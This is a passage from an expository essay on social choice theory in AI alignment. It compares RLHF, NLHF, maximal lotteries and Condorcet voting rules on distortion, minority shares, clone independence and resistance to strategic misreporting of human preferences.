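Suppose almost every comparison includes C. A and B nearly always lose, but the two people who love B give it slightly more wins, about 2.5 in 10,000 comparisons compared with 2.2 for A. The reward model therefore ranks B above A. If the starting model almost never writes C and the KL limit keeps C rare, RLHF shifts the model towards B, although A is worth about 500 times as much on average. NLHF would favour A, which wins 73 per cent of the votes against B.

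The example depends on annotators judging a response that the model hardly ever writes. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the compared responses come from the starting model and the developer caps extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. This weakens the case for replacing RLHF with NLHF on welfare grounds, since a developer could avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons between responses the model produces.

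These results still help the case for majority rule. Maximal lotteries have the best possible guarantee on average welfare, even though supporters of majority rule need not care about that standard. When there is a Condorcet winner, the proof also covers ranked pairs, Schulze and every other Condorcet-consistent rule, because the winner gets at least half the votes against the option with the highest average welfare. But at η = 10 the best possible guarantee is only a fifth of the achievable welfare. Someone who thinks intensity matters therefore has good reason to collect better data rather than settle for the best rule for poor data.

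### Giving a minority its share

The second objection, that minorities get no share, would remain even if everyone felt equally strongly. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and NLHF both always produce the response the majority prefers, even when the split is 51 to 49. If two percent of people switched sides, every response would change.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a rule that gives each option a probability related to the share of people who rank it first. The rule satisfies monotonicity and the Pareto condition, both adapted to probabilities, and two new conditions:

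- Population-proportional alignment: each option's probability is at least α times its share of first places. The number α can depend on the profile but must be above zero.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group's size limits how probable it can make its favourite by misreporting.

Random dictatorship satisfies all four conditions and is exactly proportional, but it requires knowing everyone's first choice. Pairwise votes don't determine how many people rank each option first, but they do set an upper limit. People who rank an option first vote for it in every contest, so its share of first places can't exceed its vote share in its worst contest. The proposed rule makes each option's probability proportional to this limit.

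For the 100 people who ranked three ways of handling medical questions, this gives:

| Option | First places | Share in worst contest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer freely | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| Answer with warnings | 25% | 55% | 42% |
| Refuse | 30% | 30% | 23% |

The ceilings add up to 130 per cent, so each option gets at least 1/1.3, or 77 per cent, of its proportional share. In the 12-person cycle the ceilings add up to exactly 100 per cent, so honesty, autonomy and kindness get 4/12, 3/12 and 5/12, the same as their shares of first-place rankings.

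Proportional alignment is incompatible with Condorcet consistency. Answering with warnings is the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must give it a probability of 1, leaving none for the first choices of the other 75 people. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* offers a compromise that multiplies each ceiling u by e^(bu) before working out the probabilities. The rule is unchanged at b = 0, gives answering with warnings 74 per cent at b = 10, and approaches minimax, which is Condorcet-consistent, as b grows further.

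Proportionality can lower the win rate. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule's choice beat a randomly chosen film in 60 per cent of comparisons, against 78 per cent for RLHF and 77 per cent for NLHF. But every film got at least 49 per cent of its proportional share under the proportional rule, while some got nothing under RLHF and NLHF. The results for a small language model were less clear. With preferences about writing style, the proportional rule raised the minimum share to 50 per cent, from 38 per cent with direct preference optimization, and hardly changed the win rate. With preferences about the level of expertise, the minimum share was about 14 per cent under the proportional rule and 13 per cent without it.

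The rule's standard of fairness is also a problem, because it counts only first choices. Refusal gets a 23 per cent chance even though 70 of the 100 people rank it last. And the draw does not depend on who is asking. If people divide 60 to 40 and the model draws its answers in the same proportions, the minority gets its share of the answers, but many of those answers go to people in the majority. Only 52 per cent of users get the answer they prefer, compared with 60 per cent if the majority always won.

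### Letting different users have different answers

Matching answers to users avoids that waste. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally large groups that prefer opposite responses, each valuing its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy applied to both groups, random or not, has an average welfare of ½, while a policy that takes the user's group as input can achieve 1.

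The GLHF training method learns one policy that responds to group membership. Groups may overlap, so a user can count as both a teacher and a Spanish speaker. Training a separate policy for every combination would split the data too finely, because ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations. GLHF simultaneously guarantees every group the distortion bound that NLHF guarantees for the whole population. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under NLHF. But the developer must choose the groups beforehand and know who belongs to them, and small groups need much more data.

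Another approach is to show users several answers and let them pick. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that a model that gives k answers can guarantee that, whatever single-answer model it is compared with, at least k/(k + 1) of users will like one of its answers at least as much. This is the highest share any method can guarantee, and it equals two thirds of users with two answers and three quarters with three.

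Showing users more answers from a model trained with NLHF may not help them. If users split 51 to 49 between two responses, the model can give the majority's response every time, and a second copy doesn't help the other 49 per cent. If the model instead picked each answer at random, with equal chances for the two responses, showing two answers would give three quarters of users the one they prefer, on average. Cai and Zheng therefore train the model in a game with k + 1 players, where a response has to beat those of all the other players at once. This rewards responses that suit users whose preferences the other players' responses don't meet.

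Halpern and colleagues describe similar proposals that train several reward models, either for groups of annotators or as a set whose combined choices match the population's votes. The system can then show one answer from each model, follow the model closest to the user's stated preference, or use a model picked at random. Some methods also estimate each user's preferences from a few comparisons. Halpern and colleagues warn that this could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

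### Decisions that everyone shares

A defender of majority rule can accept all this for matters that affect only the user. If one person wants blunt answers and another wants gentle ones, no vote is needed. But some decisions can't be made separately for each person. Two patients who each prefer an allocation rule that favors them can't both receive the same kidney. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose decisions affect several people, including systems that allocate kidneys or distribute donated food.

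Ordinary assistants face such decisions too. When a user asks for help with something that could hurt someone else, that person also has an interest in the answer, so the user's preference alone can't settle it. Drawing lots between policies would give the minority a share, but the assistant would then treat similar cases differently.

Indivisible decisions don't have to follow the majority, though. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, provided the developer can estimate how strong each person's preferences are. Such limits protect a minority without giving it a share of the decisions. Someone still has to set the limits and decide which settings users may change. Those are also shared decisions, and a majoritarian would put them to a vote.

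## Duplicate options and changing menus

Someone has to list the options before a vote, and there is rarely one obvious way to divide them. Security, for example, could be listed as one value or, as Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest, split into public security and personal security. The voting rules compared so far differ in whether such choices can affect the result.

Suppose five people choose between kindness and honesty, and kindness wins by 3 to 2. The developer then adds candour, which all five consider a slightly worse version of honesty and rank directly below it:

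| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Honesty | Candour | Kindness |
| 3 | Kindness | Honesty | Candour |

The Borda count now gives honesty 7 points, kindness 6 and candour 2, so honesty wins. Ranked pairs accepts honesty over candour (margin 5), then kindness over each of the others (margin 1), so kindness still wins.

These rankings are the same as in the first section's five-person example, except that candour replaces autonomy. The Borda count gives the same scores in both cases, even though placing candour, a near-copy of honesty, between honesty and kindness is almost no evidence of a strong preference between those two.

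### Which rules ignore copies

In 1987 Tideman, who also proposed ranked pairs, defined a condition called independence of clones. A group of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether some member of the group wins or whether any particular option outside the group wins. The win can still pass from one clone to another.

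Ranked pairs, Schulze, instant runoff and maximal lotteries all satisfy independence of clones. The earlier example of dividing kindness in two illustrated this for maximal lotteries. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) notes that ranked pairs needed a refinement in 1989 to handle ties.

Condorcet consistency alone isn't enough, and three of the rules from earlier sections fail:

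- **Copeland.** With the three rotated rankings, honesty, autonomy and kindness tie. If candour joins the list directly below honesty, then honesty and kindness each win two contests and lose one, while autonomy wins one and loses two. Autonomy drops out of the tie because of a copy of something else.
- **Minimax.** In the example with 15 people and four defaults, everyone ranks D either first or last, so A, B and C are clones. As a single default they would beat D by 8 to 7, and minimax would choose them. As three versions, each loses to another version by at least 3 votes, so minimax chooses D, which loses to all of them by 1.
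- **Kemeny.** In the 12-person cycle, Kemeny chooses kindness by overriding the majority of 2 for autonomy over kindness. If the developer splits autonomy into three versions that everyone ranks in the same order, that choice overrides three such majorities, with a total margin of 6. Overriding the majority of 4 for kindness over honesty is now cheaper, so honesty wins.

This strengthens the case for ranked pairs and Schulze over the other deterministic Condorcet rules, at least for a developer who expects cycles.

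### Writing the menu to help a favourite

Whoever writes the list of options can also use clones to influence the result. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta et al., 2025) calls this strategic nomination and mentions that Tideman won a grade-school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. Similar candidates take votes from each other under plurality voting, but under the Borda count a copy can help the original.

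In the example with candour, one copy was enough to overturn a 60 per cent majority. More generally, if a share s of voters prefers kindness to honesty, and everyone ranks the copies directly below honesty, honesty wins the Borda count once the number of copies exceeds

(2s − 1) / (1 − s)

Suppose voters choose between two options by Borda count, and everyone ranks any added copies of the losing option directly below the original. It takes four copies to overturn an 80 per cent majority and nine to overturn a 90 per cent one, even if nobody misreports a ranking.

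Texts are easier to copy than politicians. Berker and colleagues give the example of an organisation voting on drafts of its guiding principles, where anyone can submit a near-duplicate. They also point out that a company could enter several slightly different versions of one model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (later renamed LMArena).

Independence of clones also helps honest contributors. Berker and colleagues prove that if candidates care most about candidates similar to themselves, running is always their best strategy under a clone-independent rule. Someone with a better wording for a principle could therefore propose it without worrying about splitting the principle's support.

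Clone independence doesn't ensure that the preferred version of an option wins. In an example from Berker and colleagues, 12 voters rank two versions of one option and two unrelated options, and instant runoff elects the version that nine of the 12 like less. People who can't keep a privacy principle out of a constitution might therefore add a weaker draft and hope that it replaces the original. Composition-consistency, introduced earlier for maximal lotteries, prevents this by requiring the winning version to also win a vote among the versions alone. Most of the clone-independent rules that Berker and colleagues examined fail this stricter test, but one variant of ranked pairs passes. They also show how to adapt other rules to pass it, by voting first between groups of clones and then within the winning group.

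### Paraphrases in reward models

When a language model writes the options, clones can appear without anyone adding them deliberately. Halpern and colleagues explain that the responses a model generates for one prompt tend to fall into a few clusters, and that responses within a cluster give the same answer with different phrasing, order or length. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The size of a cluster partly reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, so it is a poor guide to what people want.

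Ordinary reward-model training follows the Borda order, so the number of paraphrases of each answer can change the ranking even if people find the paraphrases equally good. Suppose most people prefer answer A to answer B, and the dataset contains five versions of B. A then gets credit for beating B five times and may overtake an answer that does better against everything else.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) turn this concern into a condition on reward models. Adding a response very similar to an existing one should barely change any existing score, and the two similar responses should get nearly the same score. They prove that standard training fails this condition and propose a weighted version that meets it.

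The weight w(y) is the share of all possible responses that are closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. Suppose the possible responses fill a square, and the dataset contains responses at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third reduces the third's weight to 0.025 and gives the fourth a weight of 0.395. The first two weights change only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24.

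Training then multiplies the loss for each pair of responses by both of their weights. The resulting scores rank responses by a weighted Borda score:

sum over z of w(z) × P(y, z)

where P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, and each response counts as tying with itself. Five paraphrases of B now share roughly the weight that one version would have had. But the method is still a Borda count, so it can still rank another response above the Condorcet winner.

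The proof also assumes that people feel nearly the same about responses that lie close together, so their votes between two near-copies split almost evenly. Candour breaks this assumption because all five people prefer honesty to it. Even if kindness had a weight of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, honesty would still beat kindness, by 0.575 to 0.55.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. They used GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions featuring romance scored highest on the original dataset, but those featuring art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies. With weighted training, adding the near-copies hardly changed the scores. The test confirms that the problem can arise with real text, but the researchers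 designed the dataset to produce it, and they say the test doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

The greater difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. As Halpern and colleagues note, the guarantee depends on the embedding (the method that turns each text into a list of numbers), how the distance between those lists is measured, and the space of possible responses. "You should tell her" and "you shouldn't tell her" differ by a few letters but give opposite advice. A blunt answer and a gentle one may be duplicates to someone who cares only about the content, but not to someone who cares about kindness. If people disagree about whether that difference matters, a developer who chooses the similarity measure partly takes a side.

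In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (2018), the economist Klaus Nehring keeps the idea of a weighted Borda score but takes the weights from the voters' rankings instead of an outside measure. This works better for a short list of principles than for a reward model, whose developer seldom has anyone's full ranking.

### Copies that are not quite exact

Ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries need no similarity measure, but they are only guaranteed to ignore exact clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other. In a large group, someone will nearly always rank another option between two similar ones. Delemazure measures how close two options are to being clones by the share of voters who separate them. With ten options, that share averages 80 per cent across all pairs, so a pair that only 2 per cent of voters separate is unusually close.

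Even that may not be close enough. Suppose 100 people compare answers P and Q, and P wins by 51 to 49. P is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always chooses it. Now add P*, a paraphrase of P that 60 of the 100 prefer to the original. Everyone ranks P and P* next to each other except two people, who rank P first, Q second and P* third. P* therefore loses to Q by 49 to 51, which creates a cycle:

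| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| P over Q | 51 to 49 | 2% |
| Q over P* | 51 to 49 | 2% |
| P* over P | 60 to 40 | 20% |

Under the earlier formula for three-option cycles, Q's chance rises from zero to 83 per cent, and P and P* get about 8 per cent each.

Making the copy closer to the original doesn't prevent this. In a group of a million people, two dissenters would still be enough if everyone else divided evenly between P and Q, and Q's probability would then exceed 99.99 per cent. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that approximate clones can change a maximal lottery however close the approximation. But this requires a very narrow majority. If P had beaten Q by 60 to 40, two people could not have reversed the result for P*, and all the probability would have stayed on the two versions of P.

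Delemazure proves a similar result for ranked pairs, Schulze and instant runoff. With four or more options, none of these rules is independent of approximate clones, however few voters separate the two. With three options, they satisfy a weaker version of the condition if the copies are close enough. Delemazure also examines votes from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberative juries. The closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result, especially under rules that ignore exact clones. Independence of clones therefore seems a useful guide in practice, even though the guarantee doesn't extend to near-copies.

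A developer can make the lottery less sensitive to small changes in the margins by adding a penalty to the game. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses maximal lotteries to compare AI agents on different tasks. It shows that, with a suitable penalty, such changes move the lottery only a little, and that a stronger penalty reduces the movement further.

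However, the penalty can make exact clones matter again. One common choice penalises the sum of the squared probabilities, which favours spreading them evenly over the list. If people are equally divided between two answers, each gets 1/2, but adding a copy of one raises that answer's total to 2/3. The KL penalty in NLHF avoids this by pulling towards the starting model's probabilities. The penalty then depends on how often the starting model gives an answer in any wording, rather than on how many wordings there are.

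### When the new option is not a copy

A maximal lottery's odds also depend on options that aren't clones, as the 12-person cycle showed. Adding such an option can give a positive probability to one that had none. Suppose three people choose between honesty and autonomy, and honesty wins by 2 to 1, so the lottery gives autonomy a probability of 0. The developer then adds kindness, and the full rankings are the three rotated ones from the first section. Autonomy's probability rises to 1/3, although nobody has changed how they rank autonomy against honesty.

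*Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) uses an example of this form to show that maximal lotteries violate regularity, which requires that adding an option never make an existing one more likely to win. Regularity is useful when the list of options grows over time. Under a regular rule, a developer who adds a principle only has to decide whether to keep the current choice or switch to the new one. Under a maximal lottery, the developer may have to return to an option rejected long ago.

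Every rule that follows the majority when there are only two options violates regularity, as lotteries do. With the rotated rankings, any value such a rule might choose loses to one of the others by 2 to 1, so it has no chance once the third value is removed. Ranked pairs and the Borda count therefore violate regularity too. Random dictatorship satisfies it, as Ghasemi and colleagues prove, but only because it lets a minority's favourite win some of the time even when there are just two options. Supporters of majority rule can reasonably reject the condition. In their view, autonomy should have a chance because it beats kindness, which beats honesty.

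### How many options does a switch count as?

Moral philosophers have had the same argument about duplicates. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend the Borda count for combining moral theories that only rank options, and they discuss an objection that they credit to the philosopher Graham Oddie. A runaway train is heading for five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch that sends the train towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. She divides her credence between three theories:

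| Credence | Theory | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Utilitarianism | Switch, push, do nothing |
| 30% | Simple Kantianism | Do nothing, then switch and push tied |
| 30% | Sophisticated Kantianism | Do nothing, switch, push |

To allow for ties, MacAskill and colleagues score an option by the number of options below it minus the number above it, weighted by credence. The switch gets 50, doing nothing gets 40 and pushing gets −90, so under this rule Sophie should flick the switch. If she can flick it either left or right, with the same effect, doing nothing gets 60 and each way of flicking the switch still gets 50, so she should do nothing. It is hard to believe that adding a second way to flick the switch could change what she should do.

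They solve this by giving each option a size, using a mathematical measure. The sizes add up to 1, and an option's score becomes the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If each of the three original options has a size of 1/3, the switch wins by about 16.7 to 13.3. Splitting the switch into left and right also splits its size, so the scores stay the same. A measure also lets the Borda count handle infinitely many options. The weights that Procaccia and colleagues give to responses are a measure of this kind.

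The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected in 2019 that there seems to be no natural way to assign the sizes, and that any measure is likely to make the answer depend on morally irrelevant facts about the situation. Sophie's case supports the objection. With her credences, flicking the switch beats doing nothing only if pushing the man has a size greater than 2/7. Whether she should flick the switch therefore depends on the size of an option that none of her theories ranks first, and it is unclear what fact about the bridge or the man could determine it.

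A Condorcet-consistent rule gives Sophie the same answer whether she counts the different ways of flicking the switch as one option or several. Theories with 60 per cent of her credence rank doing nothing above flicking the switch in any direction and above pushing the man. The uncovered set, the rule Tarsney proposes, therefore selects doing nothing.

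## Strategic misreporting of values

All the comparisons so far have assumed that people report their real rankings. Someone who expects to lose may report a false one instead. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by doing this, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows how rare such rules are. Allan Gibbard published it in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. It covers every rule that

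- picks a single winner without using chance,
- accepts any ranking from any voter, and
- has at least three options that can win.

Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's first choice always wins.

With two options, majority rule is strategyproof, because the only lie available is a vote for the option you like less. With three or more, none of ranked pairs, Schulze, minimax and the Borda count is strategyproof. Asking for grades instead of rankings doesn't help, because Gibbard's theorem on strategic voting covers any kind of ballot, as Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2016) point out in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* But we can still usefully compare rules by how often a lie works, how many people it takes and how much they have to know.

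### A lie cannot create a rival Condorcet winner

Condorcet rules have one firm protection against strategic misreporting. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner, and a group of people who all prefer y to x agree to misreport their rankings.

1. Because x beats y, a majority of all voters prefer x to y.
2. None of those voters belongs to the group, so their ballots stay the same.
3. Whatever the group reports, x still beats y, and y cannot become the Condorcet winner.

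The argument works for a group of any size, because its members already gave y all their votes against x when they voted honestly.

Under the Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their values. Suppose three of five people rank kindness first, honesty second and autonomy third, and the other two rank honesty first, kindness second and autonomy third. Kindness wins by 8 points to 7. If the two people move kindness to the bottom of their lists, honesty wins by 7 to 6, although three people still put kindness first. Maskin reads such a ranking as a sign that the two care more about honesty than the three care about kindness, but people can submit that ranking whether or not they do. Under a Condorcet rule, the false ranking would not change the winner, because kindness would still beat each of the other values by 3 to 2.

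A Condorcet-consistent method fully protects against strategic misreporting if the reported rankings can never form a majority cycle. Suppose the options lie along a line, an odd number of people vote, and the developer accepts only rankings that fit the line. There is then always a Condorcet winner, and no group can gain by lying. But the developer has to fix the line in advance. Durand and colleagues cite a proof by Penn and colleagues that if voters can submit any ranking, every non-trivial rule can sometimes be manipulated, even by one voter and even when everyone's real ranking fits a line.

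### Manufacturing a cycle

A group that cannot make its favourite option the Condorcet winner may still be able to prevent any other option from being one. Suppose nine people rank three ways of handling medical questions: answering with warnings (X), answering freely (Y) and refusing (Z).

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Y | X | Z |
| 3 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |

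X is the Condorcet winner under the honest rankings. The four people who want Y now report Y, Z, X, although they think Z, refusing, is the worst option. Voting theorists call this burying, because these voters push the strongest rival to the bottom of their list.

| Contest | Honest ballots | After the four bury X |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 5 to 4 | 5 to 4 |
| Y against Z | 7 to 2 | 7 to 2 |
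| X against Z | 7 to 2 | 3 to 6 |

X still beats Y, as the proof requires, but X now loses to Z and the majorities form a cycle. The true majority for X over Y is the narrowest in the cycle, so minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all override it and elect Y. The Borda count would have chosen X by 12 points to 11 with truthful rankings, but it now also elects Y, with 11 points to 8 for each of the others.

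The four voters gain less from burying under rules that are less sensitive to the margins. Copeland produces a three-way tie. Instant runoff still elects X because burying doesn't change anyone's first choice, so Z is eliminated first and its two votes transfer to X.

The maximal lottery gives X a probability of 5/9, Y 3/9 and Z 1/9. If Y is worth 1 to the four, X is worth u and Z is worth 0, they get u by voting honestly and an average of 3/9 + 5u/9 by lying, so lying helps them only if u is below 3/4. For someone who finds warnings a minor annoyance, u is close to 1 and voting honestly gives the better result.

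The proportional rule in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* also limits the gain from misreporting. The four people can raise Y's probability from 4/11 to 4/9 by burying X, but no lie can raise it above 4/9, which is their share of the electorate.

Burying is also risky. The plan works because the three people who favour X rank Y second. If they ranked Z second, the same lie would make Z the Condorcet winner, by 6 to 3 over X and 5 to 4 over Y, and give the four the outcome they like least. The three might also falsely report Z second to bury Y in return. The developer would then adopt refusal, which seven of the nine people really rank last.

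The two people who favour Z have a safer defence. They prefer X to Y, so if they learn of the plan in time, they can misreport too, by putting X first. X then beats Z by 5 to 4 and wins again.

### Every Condorcet rule has this weakness

Changing the way a rule resolves cycles cannot remove the problem, as an example from Durand and colleagues shows. With values in place of their candidates, three people's real rankings are:

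- honesty, kindness, autonomy
- autonomy, kindness, honesty
- kindness, honesty, autonomy

Kindness beats each of the other values by 2 to 1. If the first person, who ranks honesty first, swaps kindness and autonomy, the three reported rankings form a cycle. A rule that then picks honesty rewards the lie. In matching examples, a rule that picks autonomy or kindness rewards a lie by the second or third person, respectively. So no Condorcet-consistent rule that always picks a single winner is strategyproof, because one person can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

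Some Condorcet winners cannot be defeated by misreporting under any Condorcet rule. Durand and colleagues call an option a resistant Condorcet winner if, for any two other options, more than half the voters prefer it to both. Those voters have no reason to misreport their rankings to help either one win, and their unchanged ballots are enough to keep the winner ahead of both.

With three options, this means that more than half the voters must rank the winner first. With more options, a compromise can be safe even if few voters rank it first. Suppose eight of nine people split evenly between four favourites and rank A second, while the ninth ranks A first. For any two of the other options, at least five people prefer A to both, so no lie can make A lose.

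A compromise is more vulnerable to burying when its opponents agree on one alternative. In the earlier vote by 100 people on medical questions, answering with warnings was the Condorcet winner with only 25 first places, and 45 people preferred free answers. If 26 of those 45 buried answering with warnings, free answers would win under minimax, ranked pairs or Schulze. This weakens Foley and Maskin's hope that Condorcet elections favour moderates, since burying works best against a moderate option with few first places.

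### How often a coalition could succeed

Any voting rule can be modified to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise use the original rule. Durand and colleagues prove that the modified rule is open to manipulation by a coalition only in profiles where the original rule already was. This result counts against the concern a developer might have that Condorcet consistency invites manipulation.

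The theorem requires that any majority that knows the other ballots can get any option elected under the original rule. Most familiar rules meet this condition, including plurality, instant runoff and Borda. The proof considers the option c that wins under the original rule when everyone is honest:

1. If a majority prefers some d to c, that majority could have elected d, so the original rule was already open to manipulation.
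2. If no majority prefers another option to c, the revised rule also elects c.
3. People who prefer some d to c are then not a majority, so no lie of theirs can make d the Condorcet winner.
4. They can get d elected only by creating a profile without a Condorcet winner. There the revised rule follows the original one, so the same lie would have worked before.

For plurality, instant runoff and Borda, the check strictly reduces the number of profiles in which a coalition can succeed. When voters may rank two options as equal, this result holds only if "beats" means being preferred by more than half of all voters, including the indifferent ones. A 45 to 40 win with 15 voters indifferent doesn't count. Durand and colleagues give a 100-voter example in which counting such wins makes instant runoff manipulable where it was not before. The distinction matters for surveys that let people pass.

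The theorem compares each rule with its own revised version, so it doesn't show that ranked pairs resists manipulation better than instant runoff. In fact, ranked pairs resists it less well. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compares the standard rules using a simple model in which a share θ of the voters hold the same ranking and the rest rank at random. Each rule has a threshold value of θ. In a large electorate, a coalition can almost always manipulate the result if θ is below the threshold and almost never if θ is above it, so a lower threshold means the rule is more resistant.

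| Rule | Threshold with 5 options | Threshold with 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny, Baldwin, Nanson | 20% | 23% |
| Plurality | 23% | 29% |
| Copeland, Black's method | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | 50% | 73% |

The model predicted the order of the rules well in real data, although nobody's values follow it exactly. Durand tested it on 11,215 profiles derived from Netflix film ratings and 10,044 derived from political elections. With five options, the order of the rules from least to most manipulable closely matched the table in both datasets, apart from two less common rules. Instant runoff was manipulable in fewer than 12 per cent of the Netflix profiles, whatever the number of options. The election profiles were less manipulable overall.

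By these figures, ranked pairs and Schulze are safer than Borda by a wide margin and safer than Kemeny and Copeland by a smaller one. A developer who is most worried about coalitions can choose a still safer method by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and using instant runoff if not. By the theorem, this method is less open to manipulation than instant runoff, but like instant runoff it is not monotonic.

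### What manipulators need to know

Durand counts a profile as manipulable if some coalition could succeed with perfect knowledge and coordination. Real groups have less of both.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) studies groups that know which outcomes their ballots leave possible but not how anyone else will vote. It calls a lie obvious if, for every member, it improves either the worst or the best outcome the group could face. Under a Condorcet rule, no group smaller than half the electorate has an obvious manipulation. The other voters are a majority and can elect any option by all ranking it first, so every outcome remains possible whether the group lies or not. The four people in the nine-voter example therefore need information about how the other five will vote.

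Arribillaga and colleagues prove, however, that some group with a bare majority has an obvious manipulation whenever there are at least three voters and at least three options, except when there are exactly four voters and three options.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how much information a voter needs to benefit from misreporting. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks to cast one dishonest ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Each network received one voter's values and partial poll results, such as the number of first places for each option or a list of which options beat which, and then chose a ranking to submit. They measured how much better the voter did than with an honest ballot.

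Borda was easy to manipulate even with partial information. Minimax and Split Cycle were the hardest of the eight methods to manipulate overall. Split Cycle is a Condorcet method that drops the weakest majority in each cycle and elects whatever is then undefeated. When voters and options were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby options, even the best networks failed to gain by misreporting under minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. When preferences were more random, the networks learned to gain under all eight methods, knowing only which option the majority preferred in each pair. Knowing the exact margins helped little more, except under Borda and Black's method, which uses Borda when there is no Condorcet winner.

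Instant runoff looks less secure in Holliday and colleagues' study than in Durand's results. A perfectly informed voter could exploit it more than some other methods. Networks given only the winner of an honest vote captured 30 to 40 per cent of that voter's gain, whereas the same information was almost useless against minimax and Split Cycle. Durand considers large coalitions, while Holliday and colleagues consider one person on a small committee, so their study is more relevant to a developer who uses a panel of ten experts.

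*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures the value of a voter's best lie by how many extra copies of an honest ballot would serve that voter equally well. With an odd number of voters, no Condorcet-consistent rule does better on this measure than plurality voting. Condorcet rules may therefore make useful lies hard to find without making them less valuable to a voter who finds one.

Another possible defence is that a successful lie is hard to compute. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) shows that this can't protect the part of a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, because a coalition that wants to make an option the Condorcet winner only has to rank it first. Any difficulty comes from how the rule resolves cycles. For one variant of Copeland, finding a successful lie for a coalition is NP-hard.

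NP-hardness results offer little protection against manipulation, because they describe the worst case as the number of options grows. Six values have only 720 possible rankings, so a computer can try them all. Manipulating Nanson's method is also NP-hard, yet the neural networks that Holliday and colleagues trained learned to gain from manipulating it under two of their three preference models.

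In a survey of citizens, the more serious obstacle to misreporting is coordination. Suppose 1,000 people hold views on medical questions in the same proportions as the earlier 100. Overturning the result by burying the warnings option would take 251 people under ranked pairs but only 101 under Borda. They would need to know that warnings was the main rival, that refusal was too weak to win, and roughly how the votes would fall. This would be difficult for strangers in a random sample but easier for an organised campaign on an open platform with running totals. Such a campaign might also add near-copies of its favourite to the list. Developers can reduce the risk by recruiting at random and withholding results until voting ends.

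A manipulable voting method can do harm even if everyone votes honestly. Durand and colleagues mention the 2002 French presidential election, after which left-wing voters realised they could probably have kept the main right-wing candidate from winning by concentrating their votes on the main left-wing candidate. People who discover that they could similarly have changed an AI system's default by misreporting their values may regret their honesty and trust the process less.

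### Returning a set or drawing lots

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes a single winner and no use of chance, so a rule might escape it by dropping either assumption.

One such rule returns the whole Smith set, also called the top cycle. In the nine-voter example, burying X changes the set from X alone to all three options. The four people who bury X add Y, which they prefer to X, but also Z, which they like less. They haven't gained if a gain requires every option in the new set to be at least as good as every option in the old one. Felix Brandt proved in 2015 that the top cycle is strategyproof by this standard. A voter who prefers an excluded option to everything in the set already votes for it against each of them, so lying can't win it more votes.

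In 2023, Brandt and Patrick Lederer showed that, under mild conditions, the top cycle is the only strategyproof rule based on majority margins when voters can compare somewhat more pairs of sets. This is an advantage for majority rule, but an assistant needs one default. If the developer picks the default from the set at random, with equal chances, the four people gain by burying X whenever they value X at less than the average of Z and Y. If the developer uses a fixed way of choosing from the set, the result is a single-winner rule, so the theorem applies again.

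Choosing the winner by lottery doesn't make a Condorcet-consistent rule strategyproof either, if voters may value the options in any way. In the three-person example, suppose a rule gives honesty some chance of winning when the rankings form the cycle. The first person can then create the cycle by misreporting, giving up a certain win for kindness in exchange for a chance of honesty. This is worthwhile if that person cares almost only about honesty, so a strategyproof rule must give honesty no chance in the cycle. The matching examples rule out autonomy and kindness in the same way, which is a contradiction because the three probabilities must add up to 1.

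Random dictatorship is strategyproof, but it achieves this by giving up majority rule. A person's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case they do best if it ranks their real favourite first.

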